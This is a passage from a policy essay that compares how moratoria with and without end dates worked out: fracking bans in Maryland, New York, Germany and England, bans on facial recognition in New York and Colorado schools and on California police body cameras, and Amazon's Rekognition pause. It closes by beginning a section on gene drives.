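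On 17 December 2014 the acting health commissioner, Howard Zucker, presented the review to Governor Andrew Cuomo's cabinet. It had found significant uncertainty about which health problems fracking might cause, how likely they were, and whether safeguards would work. Zucker's department expected research to take years to settle these questions, and advised against fracking unless conclusive studies disproved the health concerns. Zucker told the cabinet it would be "reckless to proceed" before then.

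The health department could only advise because it does not regulate fracking in New York, as the lawyers Fazio and Strell point out in *Fracking Report Concludes More Health Studies Are Needed* (2015). Its report still gave the state the basis for continuing the ban. Martens promised to prohibit high-volume fracking "at this time" once the environmental statement was complete. His department released the final statement in 2015, and the formal findings followed on 29 June, according to an update to Starbuck's *New York State Moves to Ban Fracking, Citing Health Concerns* (2014). New York became the first state with large shale gas resources to ban the practice.

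Local governments had meanwhile been closing land to drilling. The town of Dryden used its zoning powers to ban drilling, and a gas company, Anschutz Exploration, challenged the ban in court. The state's highest court upheld it in June 2014, according to a University of Michigan opinion report, CLOSUP (2015). After that ruling, a local ban could still have kept a company with a state permit from drilling.

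These local bans then counted against lifting the state's prohibition. Martens argued that, with sensitive areas excluded and more towns adopting bans and moratoria, the risks of fracking substantially outweighed its economic benefits. Each year of review gave more towns time to opt out, which reduced the gas available to extract and weakened the case for permits. A prohibition that stays in force during a review can therefore become harder to lift, even if no official is deliberately stalling.

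### Opposite answers in the same week

Maryland's final report came out two days after Zucker's announcement. The two states had much of the same scientific literature available but reached opposite conclusions.

| | Maryland | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three and a half years, 2011–2014 | About seven years, 2008–2015 |
| Who led it | Two state departments, with an advisory commission | Environmental department, with a health department review from 2012 |
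| Scope | Best practices, economy, environment, traffic, land use; health added during the study | Environmental impacts of high-volume fracking; health added during the review |
| Who did the research | Departments, and contractors paid by the state | State departments, with advice from outside experts |
| Deadline | Set by the governor's order; two of three missed | No date after which permits would become available |
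| Conclusion | Risks manageable with strict rules and enforcement | Too much uncertainty to proceed |

New York's officials studied fracking for about twice as long as Maryland's, but the extra time did not produce more certainty, and they concluded that the evidence was inadequate. Maryland's officials described many of the same gaps but were willing to go ahead. They differed mainly about what the state should do when evidence was missing. Maryland's departments would have allowed drilling, measured the results and adjusted the rules, while New York's health department would have waited for studies of drilling elsewhere. Maryland's officials had consulted a risk specialist, Charles Yoe, and their report acknowledges that deciding whether a risk is acceptable involves value and political judgments.

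The questions officials were given may have influenced them. In his order, O'Malley asked how drilling could happen without unacceptable risks, which invited a list of safeguards. Zucker's department had to comment on a draft that would have ended a prohibition, and it could recommend keeping the status quo with no immediate downside for itself. But the governors and their appointees also differed, and two states are too few to separate these influences.

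Neither study supports the idea that a prohibition default makes industry speed up the research. Maryland's study ran late even though companies could not drill until it ended, and New York's took even longer. Companies had a seat on Maryland's commission and sent experts to brief it, but state officials wrote the reports and controlled the pace. State departments also wrote New York's study. This fits the prediction that a side's urgency makes little difference when it does not control the study.

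### How much the default explains

Polls in Maryland do not show public opinion turning steadily against fracking. Had it done so in both states, politicians might have banned fracking whatever the default was. Goucher College's October 2014 poll found that 52% of residents supported a ban and 31% opposed one. Support was 43% in the Goucher Poll (2016), which put the question only to people who had heard at least a little about fracking. The Goucher Poll (2017), taken weeks before the ban passed, found 36% in favour of a ban, 40% against and 24% unsure.

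Each side's own poll showed more support for its position. WFMD's *Poll Finds Majority Of Marylanders Oppose Fracking* reported that 56% supported a ban in a survey for the Don't Frack Maryland coalition. The petroleum council's poll, in API's *Poll* (2017), found support of more than two to one for developing the state's natural gas. The Goucher figures are the best guide to the trend because neither side paid for them, although 2016 is hard to compare with 2014 because the group of respondents changed. They suggest that Maryland's legislators were responding more to organised opponents than to a shift in general opinion. In New York, the spread of town bans is good evidence of local opposition, but it does not measure statewide opinion.

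The Maryland record gives some support to the view that the moratorium's expiry date helped bring about the permanent ban. Ban bills died in committee while the state was withholding permits for the study, but the same proposal passed both chambers once the law set a date for permits to resume. If the House had prevailed in 2015 and kept its expert panel, opponents of fracking could have kept the moratorium in place by waiting, and legislators would have had less reason to vote on a permanent ban in 2017.

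Other things changed between 2014 and 2017, however. The Maryland coalition grew much larger, and Food & Water Watch reports that Cuomo's decision in New York inspired more groups to join. The two cases are therefore not independent, since New York's prohibition helped opponents override Maryland's permission default. Legislators had also learned from the 2015 moratorium that they could vote against fracking by wide margins.

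The defaults did determine who had to make the decision. In Maryland, fracking opponents needed majorities in both chambers and a governor who would not block them, in 2015 and again in 2017. In New York, they needed the commissioner to keep withholding approval. New York's ban was also easier to lift than the three-body calculation would suggest, because one commissioner, who answered to the governor, could have completed the review and approved drilling without a vote in the legislature. The prohibition lasted because successive officials did not do so, and the open-ended process let them put off the choice.

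Maryland is also an easy case for opponents of a permission default, because its ban imposed few visible losses. The departments estimated that the state had little gas compared with Pennsylvania or West Virginia. Companies had applied for permits by 2011, but none had an application pending by early 2015, and several had abandoned their leases. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a firm gives up sooner when it faces the prospect of endless further tests. Four years of withheld permits may have had that effect in Maryland, although the state's small reserves could have driven companies away by themselves. By 2017 the state had no producing shale wells, so no workers or landowners were earning money from them.

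## Fracking in Germany and England

Germany and England also stopped shale fracking until the evidence improved, and in both countries the prohibition continues if nobody acts. In Germany parliament would have to change a law to end it, whereas in England a minister can lift it with a written statement.

### Germany's section 13a

Companies have fracked sandstone in Germany about 300 times since the 1960s to keep gas flowing from ordinary wells, according to Energy Systems of the Future's *Fracking* (2024), a paper from a joint project of the German science academies. The law still allows this. Shale is different because gas barely moves through it, so companies have to crack the rock to get any out. Clean Energy Wire's *Energy crisis reignites debate about fracking in Germany* mentions an ExxonMobil test in the state of Lower Saxony in 2008, which appears to be the only shale fracking done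 in Germany.

The Bundestag, the lower house of Germany's parliament, banned shale fracking in June 2016 through water permits. The law treats fracking as a use of water, which needs a permit. Section 13a of the Water Resources Act requires authorities to refuse the permit if a company wants to fracture shale, clay, marl or coal seams for oil or gas. The wording is in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Naturschutz, Bau und Reaktorsicherheit* (2016), the environment committee's report on the bill.

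Section 13a makes an exception for research. With the consent of the state government concerned, authorities may permit four test wells nationwide to study the effects on groundwater and the rock below, using only fluids that pose no hazard to water. An independent commission of six experts from federal agencies, state authorities and research centres evaluates the tests and reports to the Bundestag by 30 June each year, starting in 2018. In 2021 the Bundestag was to review whether the ban was still appropriate, given the state of science and technology.

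The section sets no penalty for missing the review and no date on which the ban ends, so the default is prohibition. The German government's announcement, *No fracking in Germany*, explains under the heading "No time limit on ban" that the ban would stay unless the Bundestag took specific action. It also presents the consent rule as a way for states with reservations about fracking to refuse the test wells.

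### The 2015 draft

Fourteen months earlier the government had proposed a ban that would have been easier to lift. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung wasser- und naturschutzrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2015) would have banned fracking only in rock less than 3,000 metres deep. It did not limit the number of test wells or require state governments to consent to them. The permitting authority could have allowed commercial drilling in a rock formation case by case if a majority of the commission judged fracking there harmless in principle and the federal environment agency classified the fluids as harmless to water. Such permits would have been possible from 2019, after successful test drilling, according to Enerdata's *German government will ban shale gas fracking indefinitely*.

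Both the 2015 bill and the 2016 law banned fracking by default, but under the bill four of the commission's six experts could have made a permit possible without a vote in parliament. The 2016 law kept the commission and its yearly reports but took away its power to decide.

Public opposition probably explains much of the change. In the committee's report, the Greens cited an April 2015 poll in which about two thirds of Germans wanted a ban, and said about 2,500 local councils had passed resolutions against fracking. They had called the government's bill a package for permitting fracking, and they voted against the stricter version too, because they wanted to ban all fracking for oil and gas.

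### The missed review

The commission began work in May 2019, almost a year after its first report was due. That summer, Energy and Climate Law's *German Fracking Commission Issued First Report* (2019) noted that no company had applied to drill a test well. The commission had been set up to evaluate German tests, but it turned instead to other countries' experience, chiefly that of the United States, where companies had drilled around two million wells by 2020.

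In its third report, in June 2021, the commission judged the risks manageable. According to the academies' paper, it rated the danger to groundwater as low where the gas lies more than 1,000 metres down, and the danger of earthquakes as very low. It recommended measuring an area's condition before drilling and using a traffic-light system that would slow or stop work when the ground began to shake. The report also called for detailed study of each site first, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *German coalition party wants to examine ‘fracking’ option in Germany*.

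The academies' paper describes shale formations abroad as comparable to Germany's, though more people live above the German ones and some of the rock is under higher stress. American studies have linked fracking to ill health, but they cannot show whether it is the cause, partly because nobody measured conditions before drilling began. Test wells with measurements from the start could have helped to fill that gap. In *Fracking in Germany*, the anti-fracking campaigner Andy Gheorghiu criticised the commission's 2020 draft for counting methane as 25 times as powerful a greenhouse gas as carbon dioxide, when newer estimates ran up to 36 times over a century and 87 times over 20 years. That objection affects the climate case for shale gas but not the findings on water and earthquakes.

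The Bundestag did not hold its review in 2021, and hardly anyone seems to have pressed it to. Three ministries evaluated the fracking rules that June, and the economy ministry saw no need to change them. In October the utility and gas producer associations, BDEW and BVEG (2021), wrote that the ban still applied even in light of the commission's report.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine drew attention to the omission. Gas supplies fell in 2022, and the Free Democrats, the smallest party in the governing coalition, called for an end to the ban. Their coalition partners, the Social Democrats and the Greens, refused to relax the rules. Pinsent Masons and the federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, have both noted that the Bundestag had still not done what the law required.

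On 21 June 2023 the commission explained its findings orally to the Bundestag's environment committee. The commission evidently does not consider this a review, though it could be called one, since section 13a does not define the word. A few days later it reported that examining the ban was still up to the Bundestag (Expertenkommission Fracking 2023), and it repeated the sentence in 2024 and 2025.

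Nothing had changed by June 2026. In that year's report, Expertenkommission Fracking (2026), the commission says it knows of no application for a test well and expects none. It has commissioned no studies since 2021 and has found no new literature that would alter its conclusions. It put a draft online for three weeks and received no comments. The commission considers its real work finished, but it must report every year until the law changes.

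The ban has also survived a second price shock. In May 2026, after the war with Iran had pushed up gas prices, the gas producers' association BVEG asked for shale gas to return to the political agenda in *Schiefergasförderung in Deutschland* (2026). E&M powernews' *Fracking remains a taboo in Germany* (2026) reports that the government had told parliament in March that the ban and the limit of four test wells still stood. It also describes a contract under which a state-owned company will import up to two million tonnes of liquefied gas a year from a region of Argentina where fracking is routine.

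### Why nobody drilled a test well

The states' refusals are the most direct explanation. Gheorghiu wrote in 2020 that test wells in shale were feasible only in Lower Saxony and North Rhine-Westphalia, and that both had firmly rejected them under public pressure. In 2022 a new coalition in Lower Saxony, which has most of the gas, agreed that shale fracking must stay banned, and a survey that year found that 71% of the state's residents opposed fracking. The states never had to reject an application because they had made clear they would, and the law gives the federal government no way to overrule them.

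Companies also had little to gain from a test. A test well could serve only research, and section 13a gives the company that drills one no right to produce gas afterwards. The results would be public, so rivals could free-ride on them. The academies' paper estimates that shale could supply only 6 to 12% of Germany's gas, from 400 to 800 wells. Production would start five to nine years after planning began, while demand should fall sharply from 2030, according to the ifo Institute's *Fracking Currently Holds Only Limited Potential in Germany* (2023). Olaf Scholz, then chancellor, called German fracking "a mirage" for much the same reason.

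Others think the gas is worth more. A study for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a think tank close to the Free Democrats, put possible output at about a quarter of current demand, according to E&M powernews' *Study Sees Significant Potential in Fracking Gas* (2026). ExxonMobil thought German shale worth testing in 2008, and in 2022 the head of the producers' association considered ten billion cubic metres a year conceivable. The high prices of 2022 drew no applications, which is evidence against the view that low returns are the main obstacle. The evidence is only modest, because a brief price spike adds little to the value of gas that would arrive around 2030.

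Because the ban continued by default, a state opposed to fracking could refuse the test wells without risking an end to the ban, and the lack of German results became one more reason for caution. If the ban had been due to lapse in 2021, such a state would have had a reason to want German evidence, or at least new rules, before that date, as Maryland's legislators did. The law gave control over the most important part of the study to governments that were content with the ban.

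But the lack of tests does not explain why the Bundestag has not carried out its review, since the commission has said for years that it can use the 2021 report. The commission's deputy chair, Holger Weiß, has blamed the ban on ideological reservations, in a remark quoted in *Fracking in Deutschland* (2026) by the producers' association BVEG. A simpler explanation is that most parties opposed shale fracking, as did 56% of the public in an August 2022 poll, and a review could only have forced them to defend in debate a ban that would continue without one.

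### England's moratorium

In England, the concern was earthquakes. In 2011 Cuadrilla, a British shale gas company, set off small tremors near Blackpool, the largest of magnitude 2.3. The government suspended fracking until December 2012, then allowed it again on condition that companies paused whenever they caused a tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more. Since the Infrastructure Act 2015, companies have also needed a "hydraulic fracturing consent" from the responsible cabinet minister.

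Cuadrilla resumed fracking in October 2018 at Preston New Road, a site in the same part of Lancashire. On 26 August 2019, fracking there caused a magnitude 2.9 tremor that people felt for miles around. The regulator, then called the Oil and Gas Authority, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the likelihood or size of such tremors.

The government announced a moratorium on 2 November 2019, less than six weeks before a general election. In a written statement to Parliament two days later, the business secretary, Andrea Leadsom, set out a presumption against issuing any more consents until "compelling new evidence" showed that companies could predict and manage the tremors. The moratorium had no end date, so here too the prohibition would continue by default. But Leadsom did not say what would count as compelling, name a body to judge it, or order a study. Parliament passed no law,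 so the minister still had the legal power to grant a consent and had only announced an intention not to use it.

Scottish ministers had relied on a similar announcement, and their case shows that such announcements can have little legal force. After they declared in 2017 that they had effectively banned fracking, the chemicals company Ineos took them to court. The government's own lawyers argued that there was no legal ban, only a policy still in preparation, and in 2018 the judge agreed.

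The moratorium prevented the fracking that would have been the best source of evidence about tremors in England, so any new evidence had to come from abroad or from reanalysis of old data. In April 2022, with gas prices high after the invasion of Ukraine, Kwasi Kwarteng, by then the business secretary, asked the British Geological Survey whether the science had advanced. The survey's review found that forecasting large tremors remained a scientific challenge. It had little new British data because companies had fracked only three shale wells in the country.

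Under Leadsom's test, that finding should have kept the moratorium in place. Liz Truss became prime minister in September 2022 having promised to allow fracking, and her government published the review on 22 September and lifted the moratorium the same day. The new business secretary, Jacob Rees-Mogg, argued that the lack of evidence, which had been the reason for the ban, meant the country needed more wells to gather better data. He also argued that the energy crisis justified tolerating more risk and disturbance.

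This argument has some merit as a point about learning, because a rule that forbids drilling until drilling has proved safe may never be satisfied. Germany's four test wells were meant to solve the same problem. But Rees-Mogg neither proposed a few monitored trials followed by a decision nor claimed that the 2019 condition had been met.

The change lasted five weeks. Many Conservative MPs had been elected in 2019 on a manifesto that opposed fracking unless science showed categorically that it was safe, and some represented places where companies hoped to drill. On 19 October the Labour opposition proposed a motion to make time in Parliament for a bill to ban fracking. The government defeated the motion, but its own MPs could not tell whether the vote was one of confidence, and Truss announced her resignation the next day. On 27 October Grant Shapps, business secretary under the new prime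 minister, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium in another written statement, with the same condition about compelling new evidence. The geological evidence had not changed in those five weeks, and no company had received consent to frack.

Labour won the 2024 election promising to ban fracking permanently, and in October 2025 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, said the government would legislate. One reason to legislate is that Reform UK, a rising party on the right, wants to license test sites and then allow production if they prove safe. Until an act of Parliament is in force, a future minister could end the moratorium as quickly as Rees-Mogg did.

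In 2022, Germany and England faced the same gas crisis with fracking prohibited by default, and in each country a party in government wanted to drill. The Free Democrats needed a majority in the Bundestag and could not even persuade their coalition partners, so the German ban stayed. In England, one minister's decision was enough to lift the moratorium. It helped that Truss's party governed alone, but even with a large majority she would have found it harder to repeal an act, because many of her own MPs objected. The ease of changing the policy also worked against the industry. A company deciding whether to spend years developing a site had seen one minister lift the moratorium and the next bring it back, and neither had needed a vote.

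## Facial recognition in schools and police cameras

In England one minister could lift a fracking moratorium and the next could restore it. New York's ban on biometric technology in schools also left the decision to one official, the state's commissioner of education, who had to wait for another office to write a report. Colorado and California set end dates for their bans on facial recognition, and both dates have passed. Amazon set an end date for its own pause on police use of its facial recognition software, then removed the date.

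Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of measurements and compares them with stored ones. It can match someone to the wrong person (a false positive) or fail to recognise someone on file (a false negative).

### Lockport and the New York report

The New York ban grew out of a dispute over one school district. In January 2020 Lockport, in the west of the state, switched on a $1.4 million facial recognition system, according to Biometric Update's *New York State suspends school biometric surveillance*. Foss (2023) writes in *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings* that the system's 300 cameras scanned people entering the schools and checked them against a list of people barred from school property. The state education department had approved the system in November 2019, and the New York Civil Liberties Union sued the department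 over the approval in June 2020. The legislature passed the ban in July and Governor Andrew Cuomo signed it in December, which made the lawsuit moot.

Under the later-of clause, July 2022 was only the earliest the suspension could end, though Biometric Update described the law as an 18-month suspension, counting from Cuomo's signature to that month. The state's information technology office still had to write its report, which had to cover a lot under the law.

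The twelve required topics, listed in Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 106-B*, include accuracy, how long schools may keep biometric data, what should follow a breach, what the systems cost to secure and maintain, whether schools should use police databases, and how to audit vendors' software. The office also had to assess how well the technology protects students and staff, and to analyse any schools and organisations that had already adopted it. Before recommending anything, it had to hold public hearings and consult teachers, parents, school administrators, and experts in security, privacy and civil rights.

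The office published its report on 7 August 2023, 13 months after the moratorium's earliest end date. It warned that the risks of facial recognition in schools might outweigh the benefits. Schools might lack the money and staff to protect the data, surveillance might harm students' mental health, and false matches might affect some groups more than others. The office accepted that safety concerns could justify scanning visitors but doubted that scanning students was appropriate. It considered fingerprinting and similar methods less risky because a school can't easily use them without a person's knowledge.

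The Civil Liberties Union welcomed the report. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, which represents makers of security equipment, told Foss that it was incomplete and out of date. He said the newest systems had mostly solved the problem of higher error rates for some demographic groups.

### The commissioner's order

On 27 September 2023, Betty Rosa, commissioner of the New York State Education Department, issued an order banning schools from buying or using facial recognition "unless and until" a commissioner issues a superseding order. Schools that had already bought such systems with state bond money had to stop using them and certify that they had. The order lets each school decide whether to use other biometric technology, such as fingerprint readers, after considering privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views.

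The Associated Press titled its report *New York bans facial recognition in schools* (2023), while the Security Industry Association, a trade body, titled its account *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023). Both titles accurately describe the same decision, because Rosa lifted part of the original ban and kept the rest. Under an expiry date like Maryland's, everything the ban covered would have become legal on the same day unless the legislature had separated the two parts. A ban is easier to lift in stages when an official has the power to lift it.

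The order keeps prohibition as the default but sets no date and requires no review or new study. A later commissioner could end the ban with another order. The technology office has issued the report that the statute required, so that commissioner could probably authorise facial recognition without commissioning another.

Supporters of the ban therefore had a reason to want it written into law. A 2024 bill would have banned biometric technology in schools except for specified purposes (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2024). It reached the state senate's education committee that May, but the statute had not changed by February 2026.

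### Can a ban produce the evidence needed to lift it?

Rosa's order gives two main reasons for banning facial recognition. The first is the concerns in the report, including higher false positive rates for people of colour, women, children, the elderly, and nonbinary and transgender people. The second is that the claimed benefits do not outweigh these concerns "at this time", because "little information is available" about real cases in which the technology detected and helped prevent violence.

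The accuracy problem could lessen without any New York school using the technology, because laboratories can test software on stored photographs. *California at Crossroads Over Policing and Facial Recognition* (Wu, 2023) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that runs such tests, has found marked improvements. But evidence that the technology stops attacks in schools has to come from schools that use it, and the order forbids New York's schools to do so.

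Lifting the ban would not produce this evidence quickly either, because attacks on schools are rare. The cameras can also recognise only people on a watchlist, so they would miss any other attacker. Suppose, using invented figures, that one school in 1,000 faces a serious attack by an intruder each year, and that cameras would help to stop a quarter of these attacks. If 100 schools used the cameras for three years, there would be only about a 7% chance that they helped to stop even one attack. Officials would probably learn little from a small trial about how much violence the cameras prevent, but they could learn how often the system raised false alarms, what it cost, and how staff responded.

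New York could also learn from schools in other states, and the law required the report to analyse schools that had already adopted the technology. But the order does not provide for continued monitoring of those schools or specify what evidence would be enough. The English fracking moratorium had the same gap.

The order is also inconsistent about missing evidence. It lets schools adopt some rarer technologies, such as voice, gait or retina recognition, even though it calls the concerns about them "unknown" because New York schools seldom or never use them. A lack of information about benefits counted against facial recognition, but a lack of information about risks did not count against these technologies. Rosa could respond that facial recognition had documented problems that needed a benefit to offset them, but the technologies with the least evidence still ended up with the fewest restrictions.

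### Colorado's task force

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 22-113* (2022) banned schools from signing new contracts for facial recognition from August 2022, and the ban was due to end on 1 July 2025. The bill exempted existing contracts and their renewals. It also set up a 15-member task force to study government use of the technology, with seats for police, prosecutors, school boards, civil liberties groups and a business expert. The task force had to report by 1 October 2023 and every October after that, with recommendations on the school ban each time. The end date did not depend on these reports, so by default schools would be free to sign new contracts once it passed.

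The same act put permanent limits on police use of facial recognition. Officers generally need a warrant, or another legal ground such as probable cause, to track people with it in real time. Colorado's police therefore had little at stake when the school ban came up for renewal.

The legislature budgeted $11,109 for the first year, including funding for about a fifth of one staff post. The law required a meeting at least every four months, but the task force met only three times in its first year or so, in November 2022, May 2023 and December 2023. The task force's *2023 Annual Report*, its first, is dated 19 December, 11 weeks late. Two seats were vacant, one for a lawyer who knew facial recognition law and one for a criminal defence lawyer. The task force reported that it had made "no findings, recommendations, or legislative proposals".

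The meetings may still have influenced legislation. In December 2023, representatives of the St. Vrain Valley School District told the task force that schools might need exemptions for emergencies and classroom use. In February 2024, members discussed changing the restrictions on schools for safety and security, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Staff Summary of Meeting* (2024). By April, a legislative committee had a draft bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence & Biometric Technologies* (2024), that contained both kinds of exemption. No finding was published between the district's request and the draft.

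Legislators dropped the exemptions before the bill became law. The final act, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024), replaced the task force with a 26-member body on artificial intelligence. Facial recognition and biometrics came last on the new body's list of ten subjects, and its report was due on 1 February 2025. That report, Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), is about how to amend the state's new law on AI and does not mention facial recognition. Five months before the ban expired, neither body had published a recommendation on facial recognition.

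### The 2025 renewal

Without a new law, any Colorado school could have signed a contract for facial recognition from 1 July 2025. Biometric Update's *Colorado legislators wrangle laws on facial recognition in schools, data protection* reported that people expected a surge in new systems. In early 2025 a bipartisan group of legislators introduced a bill to remove the ban's end date and add exceptions. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 18 April.

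The ban now has no end date, so the default has changed from permission to prohibition. Schools can keep contracts that were in effect when the act became law. They can also buy software that analyses faces as part of a curriculum that the local school board has approved, if they get consent, and they can use facial recognition in three situations:

- to protect a school from someone who has made a significant threat against it
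- to find a lost or missing student
- to spot someone banned from school property who may try to return

The bill became more permissive as it went through the legislature. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-143* (2025) let schools look for a banned person only if a court had ordered the ban, and for a missing student only if staff reasonably believed the student was still on the grounds. The final act accepted bans by school administrators and dropped the condition about the grounds. It also let districts leave the software running if switching it on and off would make it less effective, provided that nobody uses it to identify people outside the three situations. In return, each district has to write a policy that names who may use the system.

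Both sides claimed success. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado marks the act as a win in *SB25-143 Extend Prohibition on School Facial Recognition* (2025). The Security Industry Association's *New Colorado Bill Approves Use of Facial Recognition Technology for School Security* (2025) describes the act as a conditional lifting of the moratorium, and credits schools and the industry with changing a bill that it says originally imposed a "complete prohibition". The original bill already had exceptions for classroom use and emergencies.

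According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-143* (2025), the trade body and staff from St. Vrain Valley testified against the bill at a February hearing, school executives asked for amendments, and the ACLU, a teachers' union and the campaign group Common Cause supported it. One would expect this under a permission default, because the bill's opponents would have had unrestricted use if the legislature had done nothing, and so had less reason to compromise than its supporters. The supporters got a permanent ban by accepting the uses that schools most wanted.

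Colorado's exemption for existing contracts also produced some of the evidence that New York lacks. Cheyenne Mountain School District in Colorado Springs had nearly 400 cameras with AI capability. An expert from one district told legislators about using the technology to alert staff if a child with special needs tried to leave the building, which stood near a busy highway. Such accounts show that schools found uses for the cameras, but they come from districts that wanted to keep their systems, and they do not show how often the cameras made mistakes or whether a locked door or another member of staff would have worked as well. The 2022 act could have required exempt schools to record searches, errors and outcomes as a condition of keeping their contracts, which would have given the task force data to analyse.

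### How California's ban lapsed

California's legislature banned police from using facial recognition with body cameras for three years from 1 January 2020. Phil Ting, a Democratic assembly member, proposed the bill, AB 1215, which won support from both parties, according to the ACLU of Southern California. The ban covered live use and later searches of the footage, and police could not ask another agency to do either for them. It did not restrict searches using other images, such as those from shop cameras. The act did not order a study, and the ban would end on 1 January 2023 unless the legislature extended it.

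In 2022 Steven Bradford, a Democratic state senator, proposed making the ban permanent. Staff of the senate's public safety committee found no evidence that the ban had significantly hampered police in its first two years. This finding is weaker support for the ban than it seems, because Axon, the most prominent maker of body cameras, had rejected facial recognition on them. Many departments could not have bought the technology from their supplier even without the ban.

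The bill failed in the senate on 26 May 2022, with 19 votes in favour and 9 against. California bills need a majority of all members, or 21 of the 40 senators, and LegiScan's *Votes* (2022) records that 12 did not vote. The senate agreed unanimously to let Bradford try again, but the bill went to the inactive file the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1038* (2022). Because the ban would lapse by default, each senator who did not vote in effect helped to end it. If the ban had continued unless the senate voted to lift it, not voting would have helped to keep it.

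The bill probably lost votes because the ban it proposed was permanent. Wu reports that police groups opposed the bill, and that Ting said even some legislators who had supported the three-year ban would not support a permanent one. These legislators had to choose between a permanent ban and no restriction. A short extension might have won the two votes the bill lacked, though the senate never voted on one.

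Lori Wilson, a Democratic assembly member, proposed a new ten-year ban in 2023, after the earlier ban had lapsed. More than 50 civil rights and social justice organisations supported her bill and more than 20 law enforcement organisations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023). The committee cut the ten years to three so that legislators could review how the technology had developed. The assembly passed the bill 41 to 17, with the minimum number of votes required in the 80-member house. It then cleared a senate committee, but on 11 September it went to the inactive file at Senator Steve Glazer's request, as LegiScan's *CA AB1034* (2023) shows. Legislators later replaced its text with an unrelated proposal.

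### Two camps and no rules

By then Ting had stopped supporting a ban. His 2023 bill, AB 642, would have let police use facial recognition under conditions. A match could not be the only reason for an arrest, the software would need a 98% accuracy score in federal tests, and departments would have to record their searches and report on them every year. Police groups supported it. The ACLU's director of government affairs in California told Wu that only a total prohibition would work.

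The bill failed in February 2024, according to CalMatters' *AB 642* (2023). Ting then proposed a narrower bill that would have stopped police and judges from relying on a match alone for arrests, searches and warrants. A committee held it back that August. ID Tech's *California FRT Opponents Shoot Down Another Regulatory Effort* attributes the defeat to opponents of facial recognition. Police had earlier helped to stop a permanent ban.

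Suppose a ban has expired, and 45% of legislators want a ban, 45% want rules and 10% want neither. If the first two groups refuse to vote for each other's bills, both bills fail, and police can use the technology without restrictions even though 90% of legislators want some. If the ban had continued by default, the same disagreement would have kept it in force. The actual bills were compatible. Wilson's dealt only with body cameras, while Ting's covered every source of images, and both Ting and the privacy committee's staff thought the legislature could combine them.

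Colorado's legislators avoided this split by putting the ban and its exceptions in one bill. They also had an easier task, because a few school districts and a trade body have less influence than California's police organisations. California's senators also voted seven months before their deadline, but Bradford's bill would only have made the existing ban permanent. According to Wu, earlier bills to regulate police use had already failed under pressure from social justice groups.

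### What police did after the ban

*California Hears Bid to Re-Ban Police Facial Recognition Tech* (Government Technology) reports Ting's statement that after the ban expired there were "no safeguards" and police could use facial recognition with body cameras for any purpose. There appears to be no published count of the departments that did so. The start of the ban is better documented. In December 2019, weeks before it took effect, San Diego announced that it would shut down a large facial recognition programme, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2023), a group that campaigns to limit federal power.

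After the statewide ban lapsed, San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and other cities still had their own bans on police use, and Axon had rejected the technology for its cameras, according to Wilson's 2023 bill. The end of the statewide ban therefore probably changed less at first than the law allowed.

Official denials are weak evidence of what police do, however. The Los Angeles Times reported that the city's police had used facial recognition nearly 30,000 times since 2009, although the department had sometimes denied using it. San Francisco's police may have gotten around their city's ban by having another agency run a search.

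After the ban lapsed, California's police did not have to publish anything about their searches, because the bill that would have required it failed. Legislators who return to the question will therefore have little evidence from the years of unrestricted use. Nobody had ordered a study during the ban either, so the committee staff who advised on Wilson's bill relied on research from elsewhere. They cited a 2020 Purdue University dissertation that found error rates as high as 100% when the person wearing the body camera was moving.

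### Amazon's pause

Companies can also impose a moratorium on themselves. On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced that it would stop police from using Rekognition, its facial recognition service, for one year. It said it hoped this would give Congress enough time to adopt suitable rules. Two years earlier, the ACLU had reported that Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with other people's arrest photographs.

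In the announcement, Amazon set an end date for the pause and said it was waiting for Congress to pass a law, but it did not make ending the pause conditional on that law. If Amazon had done nothing more, police could have used Rekognition again in June 2021 whether or not Congress had acted. Congress passed no such law, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause "until further notice", which changed the default from permission to prohibition.

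The same change failed in California's Senate in 2022 because only 19 of 40 senators voted for it. Amazon could extend its pause without anyone else's agreement, and it didn't have to satisfy people who wanted the pause to end, as Colorado's legislators had to satisfy the schools. If Amazon had let the pause expire, it would have resumed selling to police without the rules it had asked for, and probably faced new criticism. Extending the pause may have cost it little if police were a small part of its business.

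Amazon can end the pause just as easily, since no statute requires it and no outside body has to approve a change. The pause also covers only Amazon's product. Clearview AI, which built a database of billions of photographs from the internet, kept selling searches to police, and a BuzzFeed News investigation in 2021 found that 140 state and local agencies in California had used or tried the service. A company that pauses alone loses sales to competitors that don't, so its pause can last for years without much reducing use of the technology.

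## Gene drives and genetically modified crops

Campaigners against gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population, have asked international bodies for a worldwide moratorium, though these bodies have little power to enforce one. The main proposals have been open-ended, and no gene drive moratorium with an expiry date appears to exist. In Switzerland, by contrast, voters in 2005 banned the growing of genetically modified (GM) crops for five years, after which the ban would lapse unless extended. The government paid for a large study while the ban was in force.

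### How a gene drive spreads

An animal that carries one copy of a gene normally passes it to about half of its young. A gene drive raises that share, to nearly all of them in the most effective versions. The engineered DNA usually includes instructions for CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In the cells that make eggs and sperm, CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome that lacks the drive. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into that chromosome, so almost every egg or sperm carries the drive.

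Suppose a gene drive always copies itself successfully, animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm. Only animals that inherit two copies of the ordinary gene can pass it on. If the ordinary gene makes up a share *p* of all copies in the population, its share in the next generation is *p*². If a release gives the drive 1% of the copies, the ordinary gene's share falls from 99% to 98%, 96% and 92% over the next three generations, and is below 1% after nine.

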